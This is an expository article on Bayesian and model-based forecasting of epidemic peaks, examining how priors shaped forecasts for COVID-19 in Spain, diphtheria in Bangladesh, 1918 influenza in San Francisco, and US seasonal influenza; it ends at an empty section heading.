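In Spain in 2020, forecasters did not know whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce a peak at all. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, added a confined group (C) to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Confined people cannot catch the infection. If γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die, the equations are

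$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N} - qS + pC, \quad \frac{dC}{dt} = qS - pC, \quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I.$$

While only a small share of the population has been infected, the unconfined share t days after confinement begins is

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{p + q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}{p+q}.$$

It starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). Infections peak when βS/N has fallen to γ, as in the ordinary SIR model, but here S/N falls because people stay at home. Solving for t gives the formula for the peak time:

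$$t_{\max} = \frac{1}{p+q}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta q}{\gamma(p+q) - \beta p}\right).$$

A peak exists only if γ(p + q) is greater than βp. Otherwise too many people remain unconfined, and the epidemic slows for a time, then grows exponentially again at a lower rate than at first until the population runs short of susceptible people. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not prove that the lockdown will succeed.

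The group fitted the model to active cases, meaning people with a diagnosis who had not yet recovered or died, so the peak here is a peak in recorded prevalence. The median estimates were 0.425 per day for β, 0.021 for γ, 0.062 for q and 0.007 for p. Because γ describes how quickly people left the list of active cases, the R0 of about 20 and infectious period of 48 days implied by these estimates should not be taken literally. Castro and colleagues warn against reading parameters fitted to such a simple model as direct measurements.

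The dates below show how the peak shifts when only p changes. They come from the formula, with confinement starting on 11 March, when Spain closed its schools.

| p (per day) | Unconfined share in the long run | Active cases on 29 March (third row = 100) | Peak through confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.1% | 93 | 12 May |
| 0.003 | 4.6% | 94 | 6 June |
| 0.007 | 10.1% | 100 | None |

The first two epidemics differ by less than 2% on 29 March but peak 25 days apart. The third is only about 8% above the first and has no peak. The growth rate before the lockdown is the same in all three, so estimating it more precisely would not help to choose between them. The forecaster has to use less than three weeks of data to estimate how the growth rate is changing.

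### A 26% chance of a peak

In their Bayesian fit, Castro and colleagues used uniform priors from 0 to 1 per day for β and γ, and from 0 to 5 per day for p and q. Using data up to 29 March, they estimated a 26% probability that confinement would produce a peak. The 95% prediction interval for active cases included both flattening and continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April.

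The group also fitted each of Spain's autonomous regions separately, without pooling. The model matched past data well everywhere, and the parameter estimates were broadly similar, but the probability of a peak varied widely between regions and was close to zero in several. Forecasts were most uncertain in the regions closest to the threshold between success and failure, where the epidemic had started earlier. Near the threshold, even a small error in a region's parameters can change the forecast from a peak to continued growth.

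To test whether poor data were to blame, Castro and colleagues simulated a noise-free epidemic from the median estimates above and refitted the model to the growth phase. The true parameters gave no peak, but the refitted model still gave a 3% probability of one, and the possible trajectories varied widely. The researchers concluded that better data are necessary but not sufficient, and that beyond a short horizon forecasters can give only the probabilities of different outcomes.

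Their forecasts remained uncertain after the peak too, and adding data did not always narrow the range. In a fit to data up to 18 April, the observed cases departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the forecast dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

### Where the uncertainty came from

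Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of model. A logistic curve for cumulative cases always levels off, so a forecaster who uses one can be unsure when new cases will peak but not whether they will. The same is true of models in which quarantined people never return to the susceptible group. In the Spanish model, this is equivalent to a prior that fixes p at zero, which would raise the probability of a peak from 26% to 100%. Castro and colleagues note that modellers had to revise very precise forecasts from a variant of one such model when new data arrived. Allowing p to be positive is more realistic and includes a source of uncertainty that the simpler models leave out.

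The forecast also depends on the priors. Before any data are used, a growing epidemic has exactly a 50% chance of peaking through confinement. A peak requires p/(p + q) to be less than γ/β. When β is greater than γ, the uniform priors make γ/β equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and p/(p + q) is distributed symmetrically around one half. The data lowered the probability from 50% to 26%. If the upper limit for p had been 1 instead of 5, the prior probability would have been 78%.

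That change would probably have had little effect on the final 26%, because the values of p that best fit the data were far below both limits, where both priors are flat. A prior with a different shape could have had more effect. With a uniform prior on the logarithm of p, for example, a p of 0.002 would get 3.5 times as much weight relative to 0.007 as it did in the published fit, which would probably raise the probability of a peak. Castro and colleagues tried priors they considered less realistic and found the predictions less consistent, but their article does not include peak probabilities for those fits.

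A prior also affects the noise-free test. The fit models the logarithm of each count as the curve's value plus normal noise with an unknown standard deviation σ, and 1/σ² has a gamma prior with both parameters equal to 0.01. If n counts lie exactly on a curve, the posterior mean of 1/σ² given that curve's parameters is (0.01 + n/2)/0.01. For 29 counts, this corresponds to noise of about 2.6%.

If the test used the same priors as the Spanish fit, it allowed for errors of two or three per cent in data that had none. The table above shows how much an error of a few per cent can matter. A prior that allowed for less noise would have narrowed the range of trajectories, and perfect data from a model known to be correct would eventually identify all four parameters. The practical warning still applies because real case counts are never that accurate, but the test does not show that the peak would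 be unpredictable even with perfect knowledge of the epidemic so far.

Spain also tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, by closing all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The forecast assumed that p and q would stay the same, and they probably did not. With the median estimates from those data, a peak on 18 April would require q to rise from 0.062 to at least 0.10 per day, even if nobody left confinement any more. But other parameter values that fit the early data might produce that date without any change in p or q, so this calculation cannot prove that the tightening caused the peak. Castro and colleagues say only that it may have played an important part.

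The peak does not show that the 26% forecast was wrong, either. An event with a 26% probability happens about one time in four, and this forecast was for a lockdown that the government then tightened. *Uncertainty quantification in covid-19 spread* (Carpio and Pierret, 2021) models such changes by using separate confined and unconfined groups and inferring how their rates varied in response to lockdown measures. But a forecaster on 29 March had no data from after the tightening, so they could only have made separate forecasts for different policies, or used a prior for what the government would do and how well people would comply.

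Susanna Manrubia, who co-wrote the Spanish study, later compared epidemics with eclipses in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, noting that astronomers can already predict a total solar eclipse on 26 April 3000. People can change the date of an epidemic's peak, unlike that of an eclipse, and they sometimes do so because of a forecast.

The evidence from Spain supports the claim that nobody could give a precise and trustworthy date for the peak with less than three weeks of lockdown data and an epidemic close to the threshold, but not the broader claim that such forecasts are impossible. Claus Wilke and Carl Bergstrom chose a more moderate title for their commentary on the study, *Predicting an epidemic trajectory is difficult*. Bhatt, an outside researcher interviewed for Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, said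 that inherent unpredictability was not a new finding but was worth drawing attention to. Castro and colleagues thought that Imperial College London's probabilistic estimates from European data were likely the most trustworthy made before the peak.

### A peak hidden by late reports

A forecaster can also miss a peak that has already happened. In late 2017, diphtheria spread among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. In *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals*, Finger, Funk and colleagues (2019) describe forecasts made for Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran a treatment centre there. When they reran the final version of their SEIR model with the data available on 12 December, it predicted that cases in the Balukhali camp would peak on 19 December at 303 a day, with a 95% interval from 122 to 599. Cases had already peaked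 on 10 December, with 94 in Balukhali, and there were 54 on 19 December.

The most recent counts were incomplete because patients came for treatment some days after their symptoms began. Over the outbreak as a whole, a median of 31% of cases were reported within a day of the first symptoms and 84% within three days. The group corrected for this by dividing each recent count by the share of cases normally reported after that many days. If 31 cases have been reported and the expected share is 31%, the corrected count is 100. But patients had begun to come sooner, so the expected share, which was based on earlier cases, was too low and the corrected counts were too high.

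The forecast also depended on the prior for the reporting fraction. The group estimated that at least 7% of infections appear as cases, based on British records from before widespread vaccination, when there were about 55,000 diphtheria cases and 750,000 births a year. They chose a prior with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2.2%. When they later replaced it with a flat prior, the model estimated that the epidemic had already peaked by 12 December. The flat prior led to a lower estimate of the reporting fraction, 3% in Balukhali, so the same number of cases implied more infections and fewer people still susceptible.

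The model with the flat prior predicted the peak correctly, but Finger and colleagues would have had little reason to trust it at the time. The result depended heavily on the last data point, which they knew to be unreliable, and the same fit underestimated the later part of the outbreak. They suggest that, with more time, they could have compared forecasts from several priors. MSF had to decide how many beds to provide before it was clear which forecast was right. The model predicted a need for 316 beds. MSF provided 100 and never ran out, because it treated mild cases outside the centre.

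## San Francisco in 1918: the same daily cases under different priors

Karami and colleagues compared priors more systematically than the diphtheria forecasters could. They fitted one SEIR model to the same daily counts with two sets of priors and by least squares. One dataset covers the autumn wave of the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco, a city of about 550,000 people, where new cases peaked at 2,319 on day 32. They forecast the next 10 and 30 days from the first 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of data.

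One set of priors was uniform, from 0 to 2 per day for the transmission rate β and the rate κ of becoming infectious, and from 0 to 1 per day for the recovery rate γ. The other set was normal, with means of 1 for β and κ and 0.5 for γ. Least squares searched the same ranges as the uniform priors. In both Bayesian fits, the reporting fraction ρ had a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

### What the priors imply about R0

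Because R0 is β/γ, priors on the two rates also determine a prior on R0. With the uniform priors, it is

$$P(R_0 < x) = \frac{x}{4} \ \text{ for } x \le 2, \qquad P(R_0 > x) = \frac{1}{x} \ \text{ for } x \ge 2.$$

Before seeing any data, the forecaster therefore gives R0 a 25% probability of being below 1 and a 10% probability of being above 10. Karami and colleagues cite published estimates for San Francisco between 2 and 3, a range with a prior probability of only 17%. Estimates from elsewhere are similar or lower. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a review, lists estimates for Canada in 1918 of 1.5 if the average time between one infection and the next is three days, and 2.1 if it is six days.

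The second number in the published notation for the normal priors must be a variance, not a standard deviation. The prior for γ is given as Normal(0.5, 0.0625). If 0.0625 were the standard deviation, 95% of the prior would lie between 0.38 and 0.62, but after ten days of data the 95% interval for γ was far wider, from 0.19 to 1.01. The standard deviation is therefore 0.25 for γ and 0.5 for β and κ. With negative rates excluded, these priors give R0 a 17% probability of being below 1, 22% of being between 2 and 3, and 4% of being above 10. The median R0 is 2 under both sets of priors, so they differ mainly in how much weight they give to extreme values.

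A flat prior is not neutral, because a prior that is flat for one quantity is not flat for others. If the recovery rate γ is uniform from 0 to 1 per day, the average infectious period has a 50% probability of being between one and two days. If the average infectious period were uniform from one to ten days, that probability would be 11%. Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, warn that vague priors on parameters can be highly informative about a quantity calculated from them. Clancy and O'Neill (2008), in *Bayesian estimation of the basic reproduction number in stochastic epidemic models*, examine what common priors on the rates imply for R0.

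Prior predictive simulations can reveal such problems. *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) showed that uniform priors on 15 reductions in contact between people gave too much weight to unrealistic epidemics, so the researchers changed the priors' limits.

### How the forecasts scored

Each cell below gives the mean absolute error in cases per day, the weighted interval score and the coverage of the 95% prediction intervals.

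| Days of data | Days ahead | Uniform priors | Normal priors | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 / 13 / 100% | 12 / 12 / 100% | 15 / 11 / 100% |
| 15 | 10 | 93 / 58 / 60% | 93 / 59 / 60% | 119 / 78 / 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 436 / 331 / 50% | 420 / 317 / 50% | 500 / 375 / 50% |
| 25 | 10 | 1,971 / 1,757 / 0% | 1,195 / 1,069 / 0% | 1,219 / 1,187 / 0% |
| 30 | 10 | 1,086 / 1,050 / 0% | 1,084 / 1,046 / 0% | 3,608 / 3,165 / 10% |
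| 10 | 30 | 1,725 / 1,127 / 93% | 1,901 / 1,213 / 93% | 1,046 / 775 / 93% |
| 15 | 30 | 3,828 / 2,960 / 47% | 3,909 / 3,100 / 47% | 3,032 / 2,587 / 43% |
| 20 | 30 | 5,697 / 3,876 / 17% | 4,779 / 3,313 / 17% | 9,406 / 6,867 / 17% |
| 25 | 30 | 8,127 / 5,988 / 0% | 706 / 635 / 0% | 716 / 694 / 0% |
| 30 | 30 | 486 / 456 / 17% | 485 / 454 / 17% | 7,416 / 6,058 / 3% |

With 10 and 15 days of data, the uniform priors gave the smallest average error over the next 10 days, but they beat the normal priors by less than one case a day. These 10-day forecasts ended before the peak. Over 30 days, which included the peak, least squares did better than either set of priors.

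None of the early 30-day forecasts was much use. San Francisco reported 28,310 cases during the whole wave, according to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*, so a forecast of no cases would have been wrong by at most 944 cases a day on average over any 30-day period. The 30-day forecasts made on days 10, 15 and 20 all had larger average errors.

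### Two explanations for the same counts

The large differences on days 25 and 30 follow the estimates of the reporting fraction.

| Days of data | ρ, uniform priors | ρ, normal priors | ρ, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 78% | 100% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 98% |
| 20 | 46% | 41% | 70% |
| 25 | 74% | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 3% | 3% | 100% |

If most infections are reported, a few thousand cases mean that almost everyone is still susceptible and the epidemic can still grow much larger. With the median estimates from the uniform priors on day 25, or the least-squares estimates on day 30, the model predicts a peak of more than 10,000 reported cases a day. If only 1% of infections are reported, the city can never report more than 5,500 cases in total, so a few thousand cases mean that the epidemic is almost over.

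Both explanations were wrong. The 28,310 reported cases were 5.1% of the population, so the reporting fraction must have been at least that high. The low estimates scored better because forecasting too few cases produces a smaller error than forecasting ten thousand a day. With 25 days of data and normal priors, the average error of 706 cases a day adds up to about 21,000 over 30 days, or three quarters of all the cases in the wave. A week before the peak, a hospital relying on this forecast would have prepared for the epidemic to end.

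The priors probably did not cause the difference between the two Bayesian fits on day 25. Both fits used the same prior for ρ, but its 95% interval was 34% to 99% with uniform priors on the rates and 1% to 2% with normal ones. Within the range that the uniform priors allow, the normal priors can favour one combination of rates over another by a factor of at most about 400, and only if one is at the centre of the range and the other is in a corner. That is too small to raise an explanation's probability from 2.5% to 97.5%, which takes a factor of about 1,500. The median estimates from both fits are also well away from the corners. The sampling algorithm more likely found one explanation in one fit and missed it in the other.

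Karami and colleagues checked convergence by comparing separate runs of the algorithm. They used 150,000 iterations for the normal priors on day 25, three times their usual number. But comparing runs cannot reveal parameter values that also explain the case counts if none of the runs reached them.

Least squares has a similar problem on day 30. Its estimate should match the most probable point of the posterior under uniform priors, but it put ρ, γ and κ all at their upper limits, while the Bayesian fit estimated 3% reporting. At least one of the two algorithms probably missed the better fit. Karami and colleagues say that convergence problems probably biased some of their least-squares estimates.

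Assuming normal errors with the same variance every day also makes these fits less stable, because the last few days before the forecast, when counts are highest, have most of the influence.

### What all three fits assumed

The comparison did not test the prior on the reporting fraction ρ, which matters most for the height of the reported peak. With the mean rates from the normal priors, the SEIR model produces a peak of about 30,000 infections a day in a city of San Francisco's size. Matching the actual peak of 2,319 reported cases would then require a reporting fraction of about 8%. A uniform prior on ρ gives a 92% probability to a higher fraction, and therefore to a higher reported peak than the actual one.

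A simulation in *Efficient Data Augmentation for Fitting Stochastic Epidemic Models to Prevalence Data* (Fintzi, Cui and colleagues, 2016) suggests how much this prior can matter. The group simulated an outbreak among 750 people in which surveillance detected 20% of infections, then fitted an SIR model with four combinations of vague and informative priors. An informative prior on the detection probability substantially narrowed the intervals for prevalence, while informative priors on the rates narrowed them only slightly. The group estimated the prevalence behind the observed counts but did not forecast a peak.

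All three San Francisco fits also started with four infectious people, the number of cases first reported, and nobody incubating the infection. This implies that every infection was reported at the start, even when the estimated reporting rate afterwards is only 3%. Starting from four people, an epidemic with little reporting has to grow faster to produce the same counts. The day-30 estimates imply a growth rate of about 0.37 per day with 3% reporting and 0.22 with full reporting. If 5% of infections were reported from the beginning, four cases would have meant about 80 infections. A prior on the initial number of infections would have allowed for that possibility.

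The model also kept transmission constant. If day 1 was 23 September, when the city learned of its first case, the peak fell on 24 October. According to Influenza Encyclopedia's *San Francisco*, the city closed schools and places of amusement on 18 October and made masks compulsory on 25 October, although officials and newspapers estimated that four in five people were already wearing them. Any resulting fall in transmission would have made the peak come earlier. It may also partly explain why some fits gave such low reporting fractions, as the early fits by Grinsztajn and colleagues did for Switzerland.

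### Simulated outbreaks, Cumberland and Switzerland

No method was consistently best in the other outbreaks either. In a simulated outbreak with an R0 of 2, forecasts from day 50, before the peak, had average errors over 30 days of 358 cases with uniform priors, 388 with normal priors and 325 with least squares. But the least-squares intervals contained only 43% of the counts, while both sets of Bayesian intervals contained all of them, so least squares had the worst weighted interval score. In another simulation, with an R0 of 1.5, least squares did better on both measures near the peak. Its average error was 5 cases and its intervals contained 93% of the counts, while both Bayesian fits had errors of about 30 cases and intervals that contained 13% of the counts.

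Karami and colleagues also used the San Francisco priors for Cumberland, Maryland, which had about 10,000 people in 1918 and where daily new cases peaked at 138 on day 30. Forecasts made on day 30 had average errors over the next 30 days of 25 cases with uniform priors, 28 with normal priors and 48 with least squares. For forecasts made five days later, the errors were 65, 54 and 17 cases, respectively.

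For Switzerland's first COVID-19 wave, the group fixed the latent and infectious periods and estimated only β and ρ. They gave β a uniform prior from 0 to 4 per day. With γ fixed at 0.25, this made R0 uniform from 0 to 16. Its median was therefore 8, although the published estimate they cite is 2.7. Their normal prior had the same median and gave even less weight to values below 2.7. They also entered a population of 47,332,614, more than five times the real one. Daily new cases peaked at 1,468 on day 54, but the 30-day forecasts from day 50 had average errors of about 40,000 cases a day with either set of priors and 53,000 with least squares.

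Karami and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods, especially with uniform priors, tend to forecast better before the peak. Their summary of the best method for each outbreak and forecast length supports this only just before the peak, when uniform priors did best in five of ten comparisons. Earlier, uniform priors did best in two of ten and least squares in five. Four of the five comparisons that favored uniform priors just before the peak came from Cumberland and Switzerland, two from each. The published 10-day scores for Cumberland are identical to the 30-day ones, so its two results are really one, and both Swiss results came from fits that used the wrong population. The researchers did not use any of the six datasets to test a precise prior based on earlier epidemics, like those that later improved forecasts of Zika in the French West Indies.

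## Seasonal influenza in the United States: priors built from past peaks

Influenza returns to the United States almost every winter, so forecasters can build a prior from the peaks of earlier seasons. The records go back many years but measure influenza indirectly. Each week, about 3,000 healthcare providers report to CDC the percentage of their patients' visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI). ILI means a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat, with no known cause other than influenza. The peak is the week with the highest percentage, and its size is that percentage, not a number of cases.

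CDC has run an influenza forecasting competition since 2013. In the first year, teams forecast the week and height of the peak, and the start and duration of the season (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2014, *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*). CDC added forecasts one to four weeks ahead a year later. The date of the peak has been harder to forecast than its height. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that the 14 models that year had generally low skill for the peak week and their highest skill for the peak height and short-term forecasts.

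CDC changed the forecast target from ILI to hospital admissions in 2021, as Wadsworth and Niemi (2024) note in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy*. A forecaster cannot reuse a prior for the ILI peak unchanged, because admissions are on a different scale and may peak in a different week.

### A prior on the peak itself

The San Francisco forecasters chose priors for the transmission and recovery rates, which implied a prior for the peak that they had not chosen. In *Forecasting seasonal influenza with a state-space SIR model*, Osthus, Hickmann and colleagues (2017) instead chose a prior for the peak and derived the rates from it.

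Priors built from past peaks are meant to avoid the problem seen in the simulated city. In one example, two SIR curves are nearly identical in the early weeks, but their peaks differ by 30% of the population. Anyone who knows the history of seasonal influenza can dismiss a peak far above all previous ones.

Their model has two layers. Let θₜ stand for the susceptible, infectious and recovered shares in week t, and yₜ for the observed percentage, written as a proportion. Then

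$$y_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(\lambda I_t,\ \lambda(1-I_t)\big), \qquad \theta_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}\big(\kappa f(\theta_{t-1};\beta,\gamma)\big).$$

The function f moves the SIR equations forward by one week. The Dirichlet distribution produces three shares that add up to 1, scattered around the SIR prediction, so the epidemic can drift from the SIR curve. The beta distribution adds the observation error. Larger values of κ and λ mean less scatter. For example, if λ is 4,500, observations of a true value of 3% have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points.

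*Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Modeling Applications* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives the prior for the peak as a normal distribution fitted to past seasons. The mean peak size is 0.0144 (1.44%), with a variance of 0.000036. The mean peak week is 17.9, counting from the first week of October, with a variance of 16.09. These peaks are lower than the usual figures for influenza-like illness (ILI) because the data are ILI percentages multiplied by the estimated share of ILI patients who have influenza.

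The standard deviations are therefore 0.6 percentage points and 4.0 weeks. Before the season produces any data, the forecaster is 95% sure that the peak will fall between weeks 10 and 26 (early December to late March) and that its size will be between 0.3% and 2.6%. Osthus and colleagues also ruled out peaks smaller than the initial infectious share or outside weeks 1 to 35, but these limits remove very little of the distribution.

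The prior also links the peak's size and week, but the published covariance matrix gives 0.0187 for one entry and −0.0187 for the other, when the two should be equal. The expected size of a peak in week 13 is 2.0% if the covariance is negative, meaning early seasons tend to be large, and 0.9% if it is positive.

### From the peak back to the rates

If the initial shares S₀ and I₀ are known, the size of the peak determines R0 through the SIR formula for peak prevalence:

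$$I_{\text{peak}} = S_0 + I_0 - \frac{1 + \ln(R_0 S_0)}{R_0}.$$

If 90% of people are susceptible at the start and 0.1% are infectious, a peak of 1.44% requires an R0 of 1.33, and peaks from 0.3% to 2.6% correspond to an R0 between about 1.2 and 1.4. The uniform priors for San Francisco put only 5% probability on that range.

Once R0 is known, the time of the peak determines β:

$$\beta\, t_{\text{peak}} = \int_0^{\ln(R_0 S_0)} \frac{du}{S_0 + I_0 - S_0 e^{-u} - u/R_0}.$$

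The right-hand side does not depend on the date, so halving the time to the peak doubles both rates. In the example, the integral is about 26.2, which gives the following results for a peak of 1.44%.

| Weeks to peak | β (per week) | γ (per week) | Average infectious period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 days |
| 17.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 days |
| 24 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8.6 days |

Osthus and colleagues estimated the relationship between the peak week and the recovery rate from 5,250 simulated SIR curves instead of using this integral. Murph and colleagues point out that this added an unnecessary source of error.

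Osthus and colleagues found that their approach had advantages over the alternatives on several measures of forecast accuracy. They also found that the results depend critically on the prior. Their prior helps because it excludes many epidemics that early data cannot rule out, but a badly chosen prior could, in the same way, exclude the epidemic that actually occurs.

Forecasters can also keep the priors on the rates but adjust them until they reproduce the curves of past seasons. Hickmann, Fairchild and colleagues (2015) did this with an SEIR model in *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Using Wikipedia*, after observing that most forecasters chose such priors ad hoc. They made the prior broad enough to give a high likelihood to every past season. The intervals they forecast before the peak contained most of the later observations but missed the end of the season, when a second strain,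 influenza B, kept ILI high.

### Few seasons, and two clusters of peaks

A normal distribution may be the wrong shape for the peak week. In *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy*, Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues (2017) examined the 16 seasons that began between 1998 and 2015, excluding 2008 and 2009. Six peaked in week 13, at the end of December, one in week 16, and nine between weeks 18 and 24. The normal prior gives week 13 a probability of only 5%, and weeks 14 to 17 a combined 32%. A prior with two humps would probably describe the seasons better, although the comparison is not exact because these 16 peaks come from ILI without the adjustment for influenza tests.

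Some of the December peaks are high because of the holidays. Brooks and colleagues explain that people visit the doctor less often for other reasons at that time of year, which raises the percentage of visits that are for ILI. In all 16 seasons, ILI fell from week 13 to week 14, even when the main peak was still to come. An SIR curve has only one peak, so it cannot reproduce this dip.

The dynamic Bayesian model deals with such patterns by pooling across seasons. For season j and week t, it sets the true ILI proportion π to

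$$\text{logit}(\pi_{j,t}) = \text{logit}(I_{j,t}) + \mu_t + \delta_{j,t},$$

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). The term μₜ is the typical gap between the SIR curve and the data in week t, which all the seasons help to estimate, and δ is the part of the gap peculiar to one season. A forecaster in November can therefore expect a holiday bump without having seen any sign of it in the current season. Osthus and colleagues compared the model with all those that had competed in CDC's 2015–16 challenge, and it outperformed every one of them.

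The small number of past seasons is also a limitation. Murph and colleagues use only seasons before the one they are forecasting, which leaves six or seven for a forecast of the 2010 season. A normal prior for the peak has five unknowns: two means, two variances and a covariance. Estimating these and then treating them as known, which is an empirical Bayes method, makes the prior too narrow. If the means and variances came from ten seasons, allowing for the error in them would widen the 95% range for the peak week from weeks 10–26 to about weeks 8–27, and the range for the peak size from 0.3–2.6% to between almost 0 and 2.9%.

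### Treating the data as incidence

ILI reports count new patients, so they measure incidence, but Osthus and colleagues fitted them as if they were prevalence. Murph and colleagues corrected this in their 2024 preprint. They worked out how to calculate β and γ from the week and size of peak incidence, and changed the observation layer so that yₜ varies around the model's new infections.

They tested both versions on the 2010 season. With data up to week 13, the corrected model gave a narrower prediction interval but a less accurate mean forecast. The two forecasts were much the same with data up to week 22, at the end of February. Two forecast dates in one season are too few to show which version forecasts better. The group did not expect the correction to improve forecasts.

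The mistake does little harm here because prevalence is close to weekly incidence. The two are equal if people recover at a rate of exactly one per week and the model moves in weekly steps, since everyone infectious in one week has then recovered by the next. In the middle row of the table above, the recovery rate γ is 1.1 per week, which is close to that case.

The estimated rates, however, differ between the two versions. The original gives an R0 of 1.33, which means about 25% of the population would need vaccination to prevent an outbreak. The corrected version gives an R0 of 1.20, which lowers that share to 17%. A health agency that wanted only the forecast could use either model, but one planning a vaccination campaign should not use the original.

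### Peaks taken from human judgement

A prior on the peak can come from people's predictions as well as from past seasons. *Chimeric Forecasting* (McAndrew, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) used such predictions in an experiment with simulated surveillance data. It uses an SEIR model with an added group for people in hospital. According to Murph and colleagues, the method draws rates and initial values from ordinary priors, runs the model to find the peak each draw produces, and weights the draw by how probable that peak is based on past seasons or a survey.

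This is easy to apply to a complicated model because the forecaster doesn't have to derive the rates from the peak. But the priors on the rates already imply a prior for the peak, so the forecaster ends up with two priors for the same quantity. Murph and colleagues call this redundant in an SIR model, where the rates and initial values fully determine the peak.

The redundancy can also make a forecast too confident. Suppose the priors on the rates imply a peak around week 24 with a standard deviation of four weeks, and the survey gives week 18 with the same standard deviation. Weighting one by the other produces a prior centred on week 21 with a standard deviation of 2.8 weeks, which is narrower than either source even though the two disagree. If the people surveyed have already seen the current season's data, fitting the model to those data also counts the data twice.

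### Reusing whole curves

Brooks and colleagues did without a transmission model. They assumed that the current season would look like one of the past ones, with a different height, date and pace. For the 2013–14 competition they had 15 past seasons, not counting 2009–10. They smoothed each season's ILI curve and then generated possible curves for the new season in the following way:

1. Pick one of the smoothed curves, f, at random.
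2. Draw a peak height θ and a peak week μ from uniform distributions whose limits come from past seasons. These were roughly 2% to 8% for the height, and mid-December to early March for the week.
3. Draw a factor ν between 0.75 and 1.25 that speeds up or slows down the season.
4. Draw a noise level from those of past seasons.

The value of the new curve in week i is

$$b + \frac{\theta - b}{\max f - b}\left[f\!\left(\frac{i-\mu}{\nu} + m\right) - b\right],$$

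where m is the week in which f peaks and b is the level above which CDC considers the influenza season to have started, 2% nationally that year. If a past season peaked at 4% and the new height is 6%, the curve's distance above 2% doubles everywhere, so a week at 3% becomes a week at 4%. With ν at 1.25, a value that came four weeks before the old peak comes five weeks before the new one.

As data arrive, the method weights each curve by how well it matches the season so far, and the weighted curves form the posterior. This too is an empirical Bayes method, since the limits and shapes come from past data and then stay fixed. It pools across seasons but not regions. The group forecast the ten US health regions separately, although they found correlations between them in past data.

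The weights can favour one curve very strongly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and two curves have typical errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points over ten weeks. The first curve gets about 500 times the weight of the second, even though both would look like good fits on a graph.

In January 2014, the method gave most of the weight to versions of a single season, 2006–07. ILI had jumped to a sharp peak at the end of December, and 2006–07 was the closest match, with a smaller holiday peak followed by the main one in early February. The forecast of 16 January therefore included another peak still to come. The highest week had already passed, but the method kept predicting a later peak until well into the season. The forecast for the peak had been wide and close to the prior in early December, and the additional data made it narrower but wrong.

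One season is a poor test, so Brooks and colleagues also forecast each of the 15 past seasons using the other 14. They compared their method with five alternatives, including the average of the other seasons, a nearest-neighbour method based on similar stretches of past data, and a version of their own method with SIR curves in place of the historical ones. In many weeks of the season, their method's mean absolute error for both peak week and peak height was lower than or close to that of the best alternative. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because it used the final, revised ILI figures and used later seasons to help forecast earlier ones.

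### Seasons unlike the past

All these priors leave out at least one season affected by the 2009 pandemic, so they may fail in a pandemic, when a forecast matters most. In the United States, that pandemic's autumn wave peaked in late October. The normal prior gives an October peak a probability of about 0.04%. The uniform prior on the peak week gives it zero probability, so the method could not generate such a curve, whatever the data. The peak's height would have been less of a problem, since ILI reached 7.7%, within the 2% to 8% range of past seasons.

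*Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of Influenza Epidemics in Local Settings, Sweden, 2008–2019* evaluates a different method in three counties and reports some large errors. On 13 September 2009, the method predicted a peak of 5.0 daily cases per 100,000 people in Stockholm, but the actual peak was 12.4. The predicted peak date was off by 56 days. Forecasts of the peak date were poor again in 2010–11, but good or excellent in most later seasons.

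Osthus and colleagues leave out the 2009 pandemic because, they argue, it was a different kind of epidemic. Many people have partial immunity to seasonal influenza but little to a new strain, so the two spread differently. Murph and colleagues likewise recommend their method only for seasonal diseases, and say there is no relevant information to put into it for an emerging one. These restrictions are reasonable if forecasters can tell in time which kind of epidemic they face. They could in 2009, because laboratories had identified the new virus that spring.

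A prior built from past peaks does not cover unusual seasonal epidemics like those of 1998, 1999 and 2003, which differed most from the average of the others. Lu and Meyer (2020) compared several methods over 18 seasons in *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*. Prophet, a tool that projects a trend and a regular seasonal pattern, forecast peak height best when the epidemic curve had a standard shape. In the other seasons, a method that gives more weight to past weeks resembling the current ones did best. Relying heavily on the usual pattern therefore improves forecasts in ordinary years but worsens them in unusual ones, and a forecaster does not know in November which kind of year it is.

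A prior can allow for both ordinary seasons and pandemics. There were four influenza pandemics between 1900 and 2017, or about one every 30 years. If the forecaster gives 97% of the weight to the normal prior and 3% to a peak that is equally likely in any of the 35 weeks, the probability of an October peak rises from 0.04% to about 0.4%. This hardly changes the forecast for an ordinary season, but the early evidence needs to be only about one-ninth as strong for the forecaster to conclude that the season is not ordinary.

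### A peak prior without past peaks

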